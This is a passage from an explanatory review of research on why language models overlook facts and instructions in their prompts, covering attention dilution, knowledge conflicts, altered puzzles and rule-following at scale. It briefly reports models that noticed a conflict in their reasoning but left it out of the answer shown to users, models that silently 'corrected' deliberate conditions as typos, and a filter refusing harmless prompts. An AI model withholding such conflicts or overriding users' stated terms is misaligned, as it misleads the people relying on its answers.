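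The patterns were almost identical for stories, encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and even a story with its words in random order, so they seem to come from the models rather than from particular texts. Word type made some difference. Words like "the" and "of" mattered more when they were close to the prediction, while nouns and verbs kept more influence even at the start of the window.

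The growing preference for the end that Rahimi and colleagues found is compatible with Wu and colleagues' prediction that deeper models favour the start, because the two studies measure different things. Wu and colleagues trace information back to the original token, while Rahimi and colleagues record where it is stored at each layer. A model predicts the next word from the state of the last token, so by the final layer that state must contain all the relevant information, including anything from page 1. This explains the extreme result in the final layer, which is not evidence that models have forgotten the beginning.

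The study examined four trained models without changing their design or training, so it cannot show which of the two produced the pattern. It also used inputs of at most 50 words and gave the models no task in which they could miss a fact.

### How a prompt fades as the text continues

Dilution should also weaken a prompt's influence as a model writes more text after it. In an October 2026 preprint, Xiang, an independent researcher, tested this with the pairs of prompts mentioned earlier. The text after both prompts in a pair was identical, so any remaining difference inside the model came from the prompts.

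Xiang proves that, after t tokens of shared text, this difference is at most:

C × P × (L + ln t)^(L − 1) ÷ t

P is the length of the longer prompt in tokens, L is the number of layers, ln is the natural logarithm, and C is a constant that depends on the model. Direct attention to the prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. The logarithm accounts for information that reaches later tokens through earlier ones. The proof covers most current designs with standard attention, but it assumes that certain internal values do not get too close to zero. Xiang checked this assumption on sample texts but did not prove it in general.

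The theorem shows that the difference must eventually shrink towards zero, but it isn't useful for predicting what happens in a real conversation. The constant C is so large that, for trained models, the limit becomes informative only after hundreds of millions of tokens, far beyond any context window.

Xiang measured the difference in five small models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Beyond the first layers of the trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ t^0.6, so about a quarter of it remained after ten times as much text. It faded at about the same rate whether the two sentences were unrelated or differed by one word. The difference faded more slowly in untrained models, because more of the prompt's influence survived by passing from token to token.

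In the training records of Pythia-160m, this faster forgetting appeared before attention sinks did, so sinks cannot have started it in that model.

A prompt's effect inside the model can fade without the model neglecting the prompt. In most of Xiang's tests, the shared text was an encyclopedia passage unrelated to the prompt, so drawing on the prompt would have done little to help the model predict the next word. The prompt's keys and values also remain available, so a later question can match them and bring the information back, as happens whenever a model passes a needle test.

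Xiang then raised the attention scores of prompt tokens as the text grew, to offset dilution. The table shows the results for the last layer of Pythia-160m. The exponent is the power of t in the rate of forgetting, so a lower exponent means the prompt's influence lasts longer. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to tokens just after the prompt. The last two columns show how much each boost worsened perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

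| Strength of boost | Exponent, prompt boosted | Exponent, control | Perplexity, prompt boosted | Perplexity, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Half | 0.48 | 0.63 | +2.6% | +1.3% |
| Full | 0.25 | 0.53 | +16.1% | +10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed the forgetting far more than boosting other text by the same amount, which supports dilution as a cause. Boosts tuned separately for each head stopped or reversed the fading but raised perplexity by 140% or more. Damage that severe may have changed how the model works, including the behavior the experiment was meant to study.

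Extra attention also made models follow an instruction more often. When the system prompt said to answer only in French, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote 31% of its long answers entirely in French without a boost and 94% with one. The larger 1.5B version rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. For the larger model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text, so the benefit seems to come from extra attention in general rather than from exactly cancelling dilution.

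As a side effect, the boost made the 1.5B model more likely to begin discussing the instruction itself in the second half of its long answers. This happened in 56% to 69% of them, up from 19%. However, the test forced the models to keep writing to a fixed length, and much of this text was filler after the story had ended. In a more natural test, 78% of eight-turn conversations stayed in French throughout without a boost, compared with 84% to 91% with one. This difference could be due to chance, since there were only 32 conversations per condition.

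### Do these explanations match the behaviour?

The firmest conclusions follow from the attention formula and the causal mask. In any model with standard attention and a causal mask, more weight on one token means less for others, and the model's representation of a passage cannot depend on a question that comes after it. The theorems about many layers have been proved only for models that leave out much of what real ones do.

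Some of the earlier results on question answering agree with the theories. MPT-30B-Instruct, which uses the ALiBi penalty, did best when the answer was at the end of the prompt, while LongChat-13B, which uses the weaker rotary encoding, did best when it was at the start. Among the Llama 2 models, the two deeper ones also did well with facts at the start, but the smallest did better only with facts at the end. These are correlations among a few models that also differ in size or training.

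Other results are difficult to explain by model design alone. Veseli and colleagues found that the advantage of the start disappeared as a prompt filled more of the context window. Theories based on model design include distance and the number of layers, but not the share of the window in use. Veseli and colleagues suggest the lengths of the training texts as a cause, which fits the result better. Recent large models have many layers but show only shallow curves, which suggests that training can offset much of the bias.

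The interventions on sinks, residual connections and attention scores are stronger evidence than these correlations, but they involved word lists, short texts or a single instruction. A more direct test would use a long document in which a model misses a fact, such as the clause on page 27. Researchers would raise the model's attention to that clause and see whether the answer changes from 1 November to 2 September, then give an unrelated clause the same boost as a control. If only the first boost corrected the answer, too little attention would be a likely cause. If the answer stayed wrong, the model probably had the information in the clause but failed to use it. Attention calibration, a remedy that corrects attention weights for position, comes close to this test.

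## Why do models ignore facts that stand in plain view?

A model can ignore a fact even in a three-sentence prompt, where neither position nor length can be the cause. This mostly happens when the fact conflicts with something the model learned in training, such as a different fact or the usual answer to a familiar question. But current models also often accept false statements from a document. Whether a model follows the prompt or its training depends on how plausible the statement is, how confident the model is in its own answer, and how closely the question resembles a well-known one.

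So far, a correct answer to a short prompt has served as proof that a model can do the task. When a model fails even on the short prompt, researchers need other proof, for example a correct answer to the same problem phrased in unfamiliar words.

### Germany or Taiwan?

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts between a passage and a model's prior knowledge by changing a single name. One question asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, and came with a passage about the declaration of war on Germany. When the researchers replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage, the model still answered "Germany".

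They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

A model that gives the original answer 20% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time has a ratio of about 0.29. The remaining 30% of its answers match neither and don't count.

The researchers mainly tested T5, which they trained to answer questions from a single passage. After training on Google queries, it gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and the substitute rarely more than half the time. After training on questions about news articles, it gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. The ratio was highest for questions the model had seen in training, and it rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

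Some of the strange answers may come from damaged text, since human graders found 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. Training also affects whether a model uses the passage or its memory. A search system chose the training passages, and a passage that lacks the answer teaches a model to rely on memory. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data, the model almost stopped giving memorised answers.

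### How plausible is the supplied fact?

Later studies seemed to contradict this result. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites one in which models followed the prompt 96% of the time, and attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. Longpre and colleagues had only swapped names, while the later study used fluent text that supported the new answer.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how plausible a document's answer was. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects from drug doses to Olympic records, each with a document that contained the answer, and then altered the answer in the document. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

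One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It changed its answer to match the document when the document said 30 or 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document said 3, 12 or 300 mg.

The table shows how often each model committed a form of neglect and how often it made the opposite mistake of accepting a false statement.

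| Model | Document right, model kept its own wrong answer (%) | Document wrong, model dropped its own right answer for the document's (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.4 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 | 4.1 | 52.9 |

These 2024 models rarely repeated an earlier wrong answer when the document gave the right one. In another 6% to 17% of such cases, though, they gave an answer that matched neither.

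The models were less likely to adopt the document's answer the further it was from their own. In all six subject areas, models with higher confidence, measured as the probability they assigned to their original answer, also adopted the document's answer less often.

The low figures in the first column may understate the risk for someone who writes a long brief. Correct documents mostly contain believable values, but a true fact can be as surprising as an altered one. A notice period of 90 days is unusual, and a model might be less likely to accept it than one of 45 days. This is an extrapolation, because *ClashEval* did not test true facts that look false.

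### When is it right to reject the prompt?

The true answer to the question about the First World War is "Germany", so a user who wants to know what happened is better off with a model that ignores the altered passage. The same applies to a document that gives a drug dose ten times too high. But the notice period in the buyer's contract is whatever the contract says, however unusual. A model should accept the prompt's version when the prompt is the authority on the matter, and tell the user when the prompt reports something about the world that looks wrong.

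Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether current models do this. They selected 86 exam questions on health, psychology and economics that all five of their models could reliably answer, then had a language model write a document supporting a plausible wrong answer. They also used two older sets of conflicts.

In multiple-choice tests, the models adopted the document's answer most of the time, except on one of the older sets, which contained openly absurd claims. Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most often and drew the fewest warnings. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts more than the others. Gemini and two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer shown to the user.

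Every model was much more likely to keep its own answer when it flagged the conflict. Flagging may not cause a model to keep its answer, since a claim that looks suspicious would make both more likely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a similar weakness in GPT-5.2, whose accuracy on questions about stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible false claim.

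These results suggest that reliance on stored facts is a minor cause of neglect in current models, at least when a document states the competing fact clearly. The buyer's contract is also private, so the model has no stored fact about its notice period. But it tends to associate such contracts with 30 days, and researchers have used altered puzzles to study tendencies of this kind.

### Famous puzzles with one change

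A well-known puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? At each meeting, two of the counts fall by one and the third rises by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to match, two counts must reach zero, so their difference must also be zero. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and steps of three can't turn any of these into zero, so the chameleons can't all end up the same colour.

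In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed the 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. The researchers made similar changes to 97 puzzles, so that each had an obvious answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version |
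|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |

All ten models in this comparison did worse on the easy puzzles than on the hard ones. To check whether the familiar wording was responsible, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting and the same logic, for example by replacing chameleons with football fans who switch teams. All nine models in this second test did better on the rewritten puzzles, by 5 to 19 percentage points. The gain for o3 was only about three puzzles, which could be chance, but the fact that all nine models improved suggests that resemblance to a famous puzzle lowers scores somewhat.

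The mistakes support the same explanation. About a fifth of o1's answers to the easy puzzles were wrong and came with a solution nearly identical to the original puzzle's. o1 could also reach a correct answer through the wrong solution. It correctly answered yes to the chameleon puzzle, but by reworking the proof for the original numbers, and it never mentioned that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off.

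### Does reasoning make the habit weaker?

The reasoning models in that study did better than most of the others, but they were also newer or stronger in other ways. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares more closely matched models, mostly two modes or closely related versions of the same model. Its test has 84 altered maths problems and 80 altered puzzles. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the number never changes. One reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and calculated the famous Fibonacci sequence of growing rabbit numbers.

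The table gives results for the puzzles. The last column shows how often the early part of the reasoning reflected the puzzle's actual conditions, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Correct without reasoning (%) | Correct with reasoning (%) | Conditions understood, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 97.3 |
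| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 94.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 79.7 |

Reasoning made three of these models perform much worse and made little difference to the other two. An older Qwen model did slightly better with reasoning. The 80 puzzles come from only ten basic ideas, so one strong habit can affect many results.

The two Qwen3 models usually understood the changed condition and still gave the standard answer. In some of their reasoning, they treated the change as a typo or a translation error. For example, one problem included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a model took the word "not" for a mistake. Quietly correcting users' typos is often helpful, but it is dangerous in a contract, where an odd clause may be there because someone negotiated it.

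Cutting the reasoning short is a poor solution. A 2,000-token limit raised Qwen3-32B's score on altered competition problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%.

### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media in which a user wants a clean car, lives 50 metres from a car wash, and asks whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. The prompt states the goal but not this requirement, so the case differs from neglect of a stated fact. It still shows whether a model's answer takes account of the goal or only of the short distance.

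Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, cite a test in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials. They also point out that a correct answer proves little, because a model that always recommends driving would get full marks. They therefore wrote 100 scenarios in pairs, in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. Someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, can walk. The score is a kind of removal test:

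selectivity = share choosing the demanding option when it is needed − share choosing it when it is not

The "demanding option", such as driving, is the one that meets the hidden requirement. The table gives percentages for four of the ten models and for the human raters.

| | Chosen when needed | Chosen when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 87.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 81.6 |
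| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41.0 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 86.7 |

The human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep. Even so, most of the models are clearly less selective than people. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement in this test, but it often acted on requirements that weren't there. Models missed requirements most often in cases like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. In those cases, GPT-5.4 chose the right option only 47% of the time.

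Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models favoured walking. As a comparison, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. If the models had inferred that the car must be at the car wash, distance should have made no difference to the car wash question. But the preference for walking fell with distance along much the same curve for both questions, and the car wash only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. For six of the seven models, this shift was too small to outweigh the effect of a short distance. The seventh, gpt-oss-120b, gave the right answer, but only because it had little preference for walking to begin with.

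Putting more facts in the prompt doesn't always help. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each condition. The model never answered the bare question correctly. It was right 30% of the time when the prompt described the user's car and where it was parked, and 85% when the prompt instead made the model set out the situation and the task before answering. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that such instructions worked in all 100 trials on their own with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they were part of a larger prompt, they worked in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with another. Both studies used a single question, and neither result shows whether the model would recommend walking to buy a gift card.

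Models can also notice a problem and still go along with the request. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests for things that cannot work, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, recognised the problem but went along with the request in 44.0% of cases, and recognised it and refused in 27.1%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 13.5% and 54.8%. The researchers kept requests that had already fooled a model, so these rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in everyday use. The models could often supply the relevant facts when later asked about them without the original task.

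### Was the ignored fact encoded at all?

A model's written reasoning gives some evidence that it took in a fact before ignoring it, but a model can use information without writing it down. Researchers can look for such information with a probe, a small program trained to read one particular thing from the numbers that make up the model's internal states.

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, did this with three small open models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used the two tasks from *Lost in the Middle*, with 100 pairs of random strings or 30 passages in each prompt, so position and length could play a part here. At every layer, they took the state x of the last token in the prompt and trained a probe to predict where the needed item was. The probe gives each possible position j a score and picks the highest:

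score_j = W_j · x + b_j

W_j is a list of weights and b_j is a single number. The researchers fitted both to examples labeled with the correct position, then tested the probe on prompts with different strings or passages.

For the random strings, the probe at the best layer found the right position almost every time, even when the model gave a wrong answer or responded that the string wasn't in the list. For the passages, the best probe was also right more often than the model, wherever the answer appeared. That comparison is weaker because it compares only averages and doesn't include the probe's success rate on the questions the model got wrong.

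The result for random strings shows that the model found the requested string in the list and failed afterwards. The string itself contains no clue to its place in the list, so its position could appear in the final state only if the model had already matched the string to the list.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model could have given the right answer. The probe reads a position, such as "pair 57", but the task is to copy the string stored there, and the final state may contain the position without the string. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing where a document is differs from being able to cite it. Unlike the model, the probe was also trained to find which combination of thousands of numbers reveals the position, and the model's later layers may never use that combination. Choosing the best layer afterwards gives the probe a further advantage.

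Some failures may occur because the model locates the needed passage too late. When the passage was in the middle of the prompt, its position became readable only in later layers, and the later this happened, the less often the model answered correctly. The model may then have too few layers left to retrieve the content and turn it into an answer. The correlation doesn't establish this, since harder questions could both delay locating the passage and produce more errors.

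To find out whether a model can use the encoded information, researchers would have to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes. If they altered the part that encodes "pair 57" to encode "pair 12", and the model then returned the twelfth string, the model must have been using that information. If the probe's reading changed but the answer did not, the probe had found something the model did not use to produce the answer.

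## Are instructions dropped as prompts and conversations grow?

Models follow a smaller share of their instructions when a prompt contains many of them, when the same response must also complete a demanding task, and when the user gave them much earlier in a long conversation. The newest models have improved a great deal on the simplest kind of instruction, and in one 2026 test several of them included all 500 required words in a report. But in another test, five models almost never wrote an essay that followed all 80 rules of various kinds.

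An instruction such as "use no commas" applies to every sentence of an answer, so the model has many chances to break it, whereas a fact usually matters at only one point.

### Hundreds of required words

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write business reports using the exact words on a list, such as "accountability". Each word counted as one instruction, and the lists ran from 10 words to 500. A program searched each report for the listed words. The table shows the percentage of words that six of the models included, averaged over five runs.

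| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
| o3, high effort | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99.6 | 94.8 | 72.9 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 82.8 | 49.0 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

The researchers describe three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 included nearly every word until the list reached a threshold of 150 words or more, then got worse and less consistent. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined roughly in a straight line. Llama 4 Scout and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost most of their accuracy early and then levelled off. The first two patterns are hard to tell apart in these results because GPT-4.1 also included at least 95% of the words in lists of up to 100.

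When models failed on long lists, they mostly left a required word out instead of using a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability". When given 500 required words, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 for every one it altered. But some omissions may come from a tendency to write short reports. o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens for the longest lists, so fitting in every required word would have meant using one about every third word.

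Models missed words near the end of a list more often than words near the start, mainly in lists of medium length. Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. A model that misses 4% of the early words and 8% of the late ones has a ratio of 2. The ratio peaked in lists of 150 to 200 words and mostly settled between 1.0 and 1.5 in lists of more than 300. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was 2.67 with 100 words, 1.77 with 250 and 1.39 with 500.

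The researchers conclude that when models have too many instructions to follow, they stop favouring the early ones and fail throughout the list. Part of the change is arithmetic, though, because a model that misses half of the early words cannot have a ratio above 2. The ratios for strong models on short lists are also based on few errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about eight words across its five lists of 100.

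The scores are now badly out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a rerun from May 2026. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, has not yet published the work as a formal paper. Three of the original models gave nearly the same results, with differences of up to about ten points at 500 words. The newer models reached 100% at 500 words, so Arize built a 10,000-word vocabulary to find their limits.

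DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words when asked to include about 750, and it left out nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Beyond 5,000, the failures often did not resemble forgetting. Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report, while GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped and explained that the request was impractical. Claude refused some prompts, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide".

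Arize argues that developers can now write far longer instructions for their agents. The test supports this only for instructions to include a particular word, which are easy to follow because the word can go anywhere in the report and only has to appear once. Rules about tone or sentence length are more demanding because the model has to follow them throughout the report.

### The arithmetic of keeping every rule

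Jaroslawicz and colleagues scored the average share of instructions followed. Someone who needs an answer without any violations should look at joint compliance, the share of answers that satisfy every instruction in the prompt. If a model keeps each of n rules with probability p, and each rule independently of the others, then:

joint compliance = p^n

Suppose the buyer has 80 house rules for letters to suppliers and the model follows each one 98% of the time. The average letter then breaks 1.6 rules, and only about 20% of letters (0.98^80) break none. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, in percent.

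| Each rule kept | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 36 | 13 | 2 |
| 98% | 82 | 67 | 45 | 20 |
| 99% | 90 | 82 | 67 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 99 | 98 | 96 | 92 |

To follow all 80 rules in nine letters out of ten, the model could break each rule only about once in 760 letters.

Eliav (2026) measured joint compliance directly in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, all of which a program could check. Every list contained the same five rules, which set a word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The other rules each required or banned a particular word. Each percentage in the table comes from 160 essays.

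| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

With 120 or 160 rules, no model wrote an essay that followed them all. The share of essays that followed every rule fell much faster than the formula predicts. Sonnet 5's score with ten rules implies that it followed each rule 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its essays should have followed all 40 rules, but only 24% did. The added rules were also easier than the original five, which should have slowed the decline.

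Eliav reports that the collapse by 80 rules also appears when only the five fixed rules count, so scattered slips across dozens of rules are unlikely to be the whole explanation. As the list of required words grows, an essay with a word limit has less room for them. If the model can no longer keep to the limit, joint compliance drops to zero even if it follows the other 79 rules. To that extent, the test measures how compatible the rules are as well as how many the model can track.

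The layout of the rules made little difference to the collapse. Eliav tried bullet points, plain lines, prose and a table, and found that no format was consistently best. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised the average share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash. Gemini also did far worse than usual when 40 or more rules were written as prose or a table. Many of those responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model checking the rules.

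### Why rules are not independent

The formula assumes that the model is equally likely to follow each rule, independently of the others, but rules differ greatly in difficulty. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o's success rate on single rules ranged from 100% for adding a title to 62% for getting the count of a specific character right. Adding the counting rule to a prompt would lower the chance of following every rule as much as adding about 24 rules that the model follows 98% of the time.

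Rules can also conflict. A model can meet a word limit or a required number of bullet points separately, but adding a bullet to reach the required number may push it over the word limit. When rules conflict, models follow all of them at once less often than the formula predicts.

When failures cluster in a few letters, more letters are perfect at the same average success rate. Suppose a model ignores every rule in one letter out of 50 and follows every rule in the rest. Each rule still has a success rate of 98%, but 98% of the letters are perfect instead of 20%. Gemini Flash's missing essays are failures of this kind, because a response without an essay breaks many rules at once. The buyer therefore can't work out from an average success rate how many letters she will have to correct, and has to count the perfect letters instead.

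Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, designed a task whose rules are alike and separate. The model gets a meaningless text and a list of word replacements to make in it. GPT-4o mini, an older model, could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. At the highest density of replacements, it could follow about half as many. At 95% accuracy, a text that used each of 37 rules once would be free of errors only about 15% of the time.

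### When a task competes with the rules

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether models follow a formatting rule less often when they are given an additional task. Each of 90 prompts contained a small writing task with one rule, such as writing an essay in capital letters. Mittal then added an unrelated task to the end of each prompt without changing the rest. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the rule.

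| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| One maths problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three maths problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five maths problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| Summary of a news article | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

The paper's summary reports losses of 2% to 21%, while the table shows drops of 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. Adding maths problems did not always increase violations, and DeepSeek and Llama had fewer violations with three problems than with one. The results with several problems come from fewer prompts, so they are less certain.

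The type of rule mattered more than the amount of work. When Mittal added one maths problem, compliance with a rule to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and by 17 for each of the other two models. Compliance with a rule to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, fell by 50 points for Llama but rose by six for o4-mini. Compliance held steadiest for rules that forbid something. It did not fall for any model when the rule banned particular words, and it fell only for DeepSeek when the rule banned commas. Each type of rule was tested with six prompts, so the exact sizes of these drops are unreliable, but the contrast between endings and bans is large.

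Mittal compares this to prospective memory, the human ability to remember to do something later. A ban applies to every word the model writes, but an instruction to end with a certain phrase applies only after the model has written hundreds of tokens.

Many of the failures occurred because the checker applied a rule meant for one task to the whole answer. In one, o4-mini was told to end a rap about Alexander the Great with "Peace!" and write nothing after it. The model did so, then added the news summary that the prompt also requested. In another, it listed three dog names in three bullet points, as instructed, and then used dashes to set out the maths. The checker counted seven bullets and marked the answer wrong. Most users would say that both answers followed the rule.

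Mittal examined 187 answers in which a model solved the added task but broke a rule that it followed without that task. Mittal classified 169 of them as cases where the model applied the rule to only part of the answer. Some of these are real lapses. For example, DeepSeek was told to avoid commas in its response, and it did so while rewriting a sentence but then used two in the arithmetic. Others are reasonable readings of an ambiguous prompt, so the drops in the table include both.

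The remedy Mittal tested has the same problem. A second set of prompts put the rule first, under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", and ended by telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%, higher than in most of the prompts without any added task. But these prompts also left out the original writing task, so the model had less to do and only one task the rule could apply to. The gain therefore can't be credited to the reminder alone.

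A further experiment isolates the reminder's effect better because it changed only the final sentence. The prompts contained one to five rules and up to three maths problems. Across all combinations, the reminder raised joint compliance by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. It appeared to help a lot in some combinations and do harm in others, but each combination had only ten prompts per model, so one answer could move a score by ten points.

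The share of answers that followed every rule fell as the number of rules and the amount of work increased. With five rules, o4-mini's share fell from 55% with no maths problems to 32.5% with three. Llama's fell from 95% to 75%, while DeepSeek's stayed at 65%.

Mittal also reports that formatting rules made models worse at the tasks. o4-mini scored 93% on maths with one problem and no rule, 27% with three problems and a rule, and 54% with five problems and a rule. The first two scores differ in the number of problems as well as the rule. If the rule had used up the model's capacity for maths, five problems should have been harder than three, so something else probably contributed to the 27%.

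Instructions for real agents combine all these difficulties. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from agent applications. They averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each, and included conditional rules and descriptions of how to use tools. According to Kutomanov's review of the research, the best model in that study fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. A model could score this low and still follow most of what the developers wrote, since one that kept each of 12 independent rules 90% of the time would keep all 12 only about 28% of the time. A coding agent's project file can easily hold more than 12 rules.

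### Instructions scattered through a conversation

Users often add rules during a conversation and expect them to stay in force. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models keep following such rules, using 71 conversations about images, each up to 20 turns long. Between questions, the user added up to six lasting instructions, such as starting every sentence with the letter S or writing no more than four sentences. The share of instructions in force that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed fell from an average of 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Human writers followed 94%.

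The decline over time may be partly due to the number of instructions, which also grew in later turns. Most conversations reached all six instructions between the sixth and tenth turns. Claude followed 100% of instructions when one was in force and 74% when six were. Gemini's rate fell from 68% with one instruction to 40% with six.

Epstein and colleagues then repeated all the instructions at the end of the prompt and left the originals in place. The number of instructions and the conversation stayed the same. Gemini's average over all turns rose from 47.3% to 73.9%, GPT-4o's from 64.7% to 85.6%, and Claude's from 77.1% to 97.4%. They report an average gain of 22.3 points.

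Repeating the instructions in one recent list restored almost nine tenths of Claude's lost compliance, so it could follow nearly all of them when they were together. Gemini regained only half, so it evidently had trouble following the instructions as well as finding them. Repetition did not make any of the models dependable. When the researchers generated four answers at each turn, all four followed every instruction in 43% of cases with the repetition, up from 16% without it.

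These models are two years old, and the repeated list changed two things at once by putting the instructions near the end and gathering them in one place. The result still shows that a model can break a rule it would have followed if the rule had appeared elsewhere in the conversation.

### One rule for fifty turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of conversation length separately from the effect of the number of rules. They extracted rules from real chatbot conversations, such as being snarky or avoiding pronouns in every response, and wrote 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns. In one version, the user gives only one rule, in the first message. Accuracy still fell by 26% between the first turn and the last, on average across 11 models.

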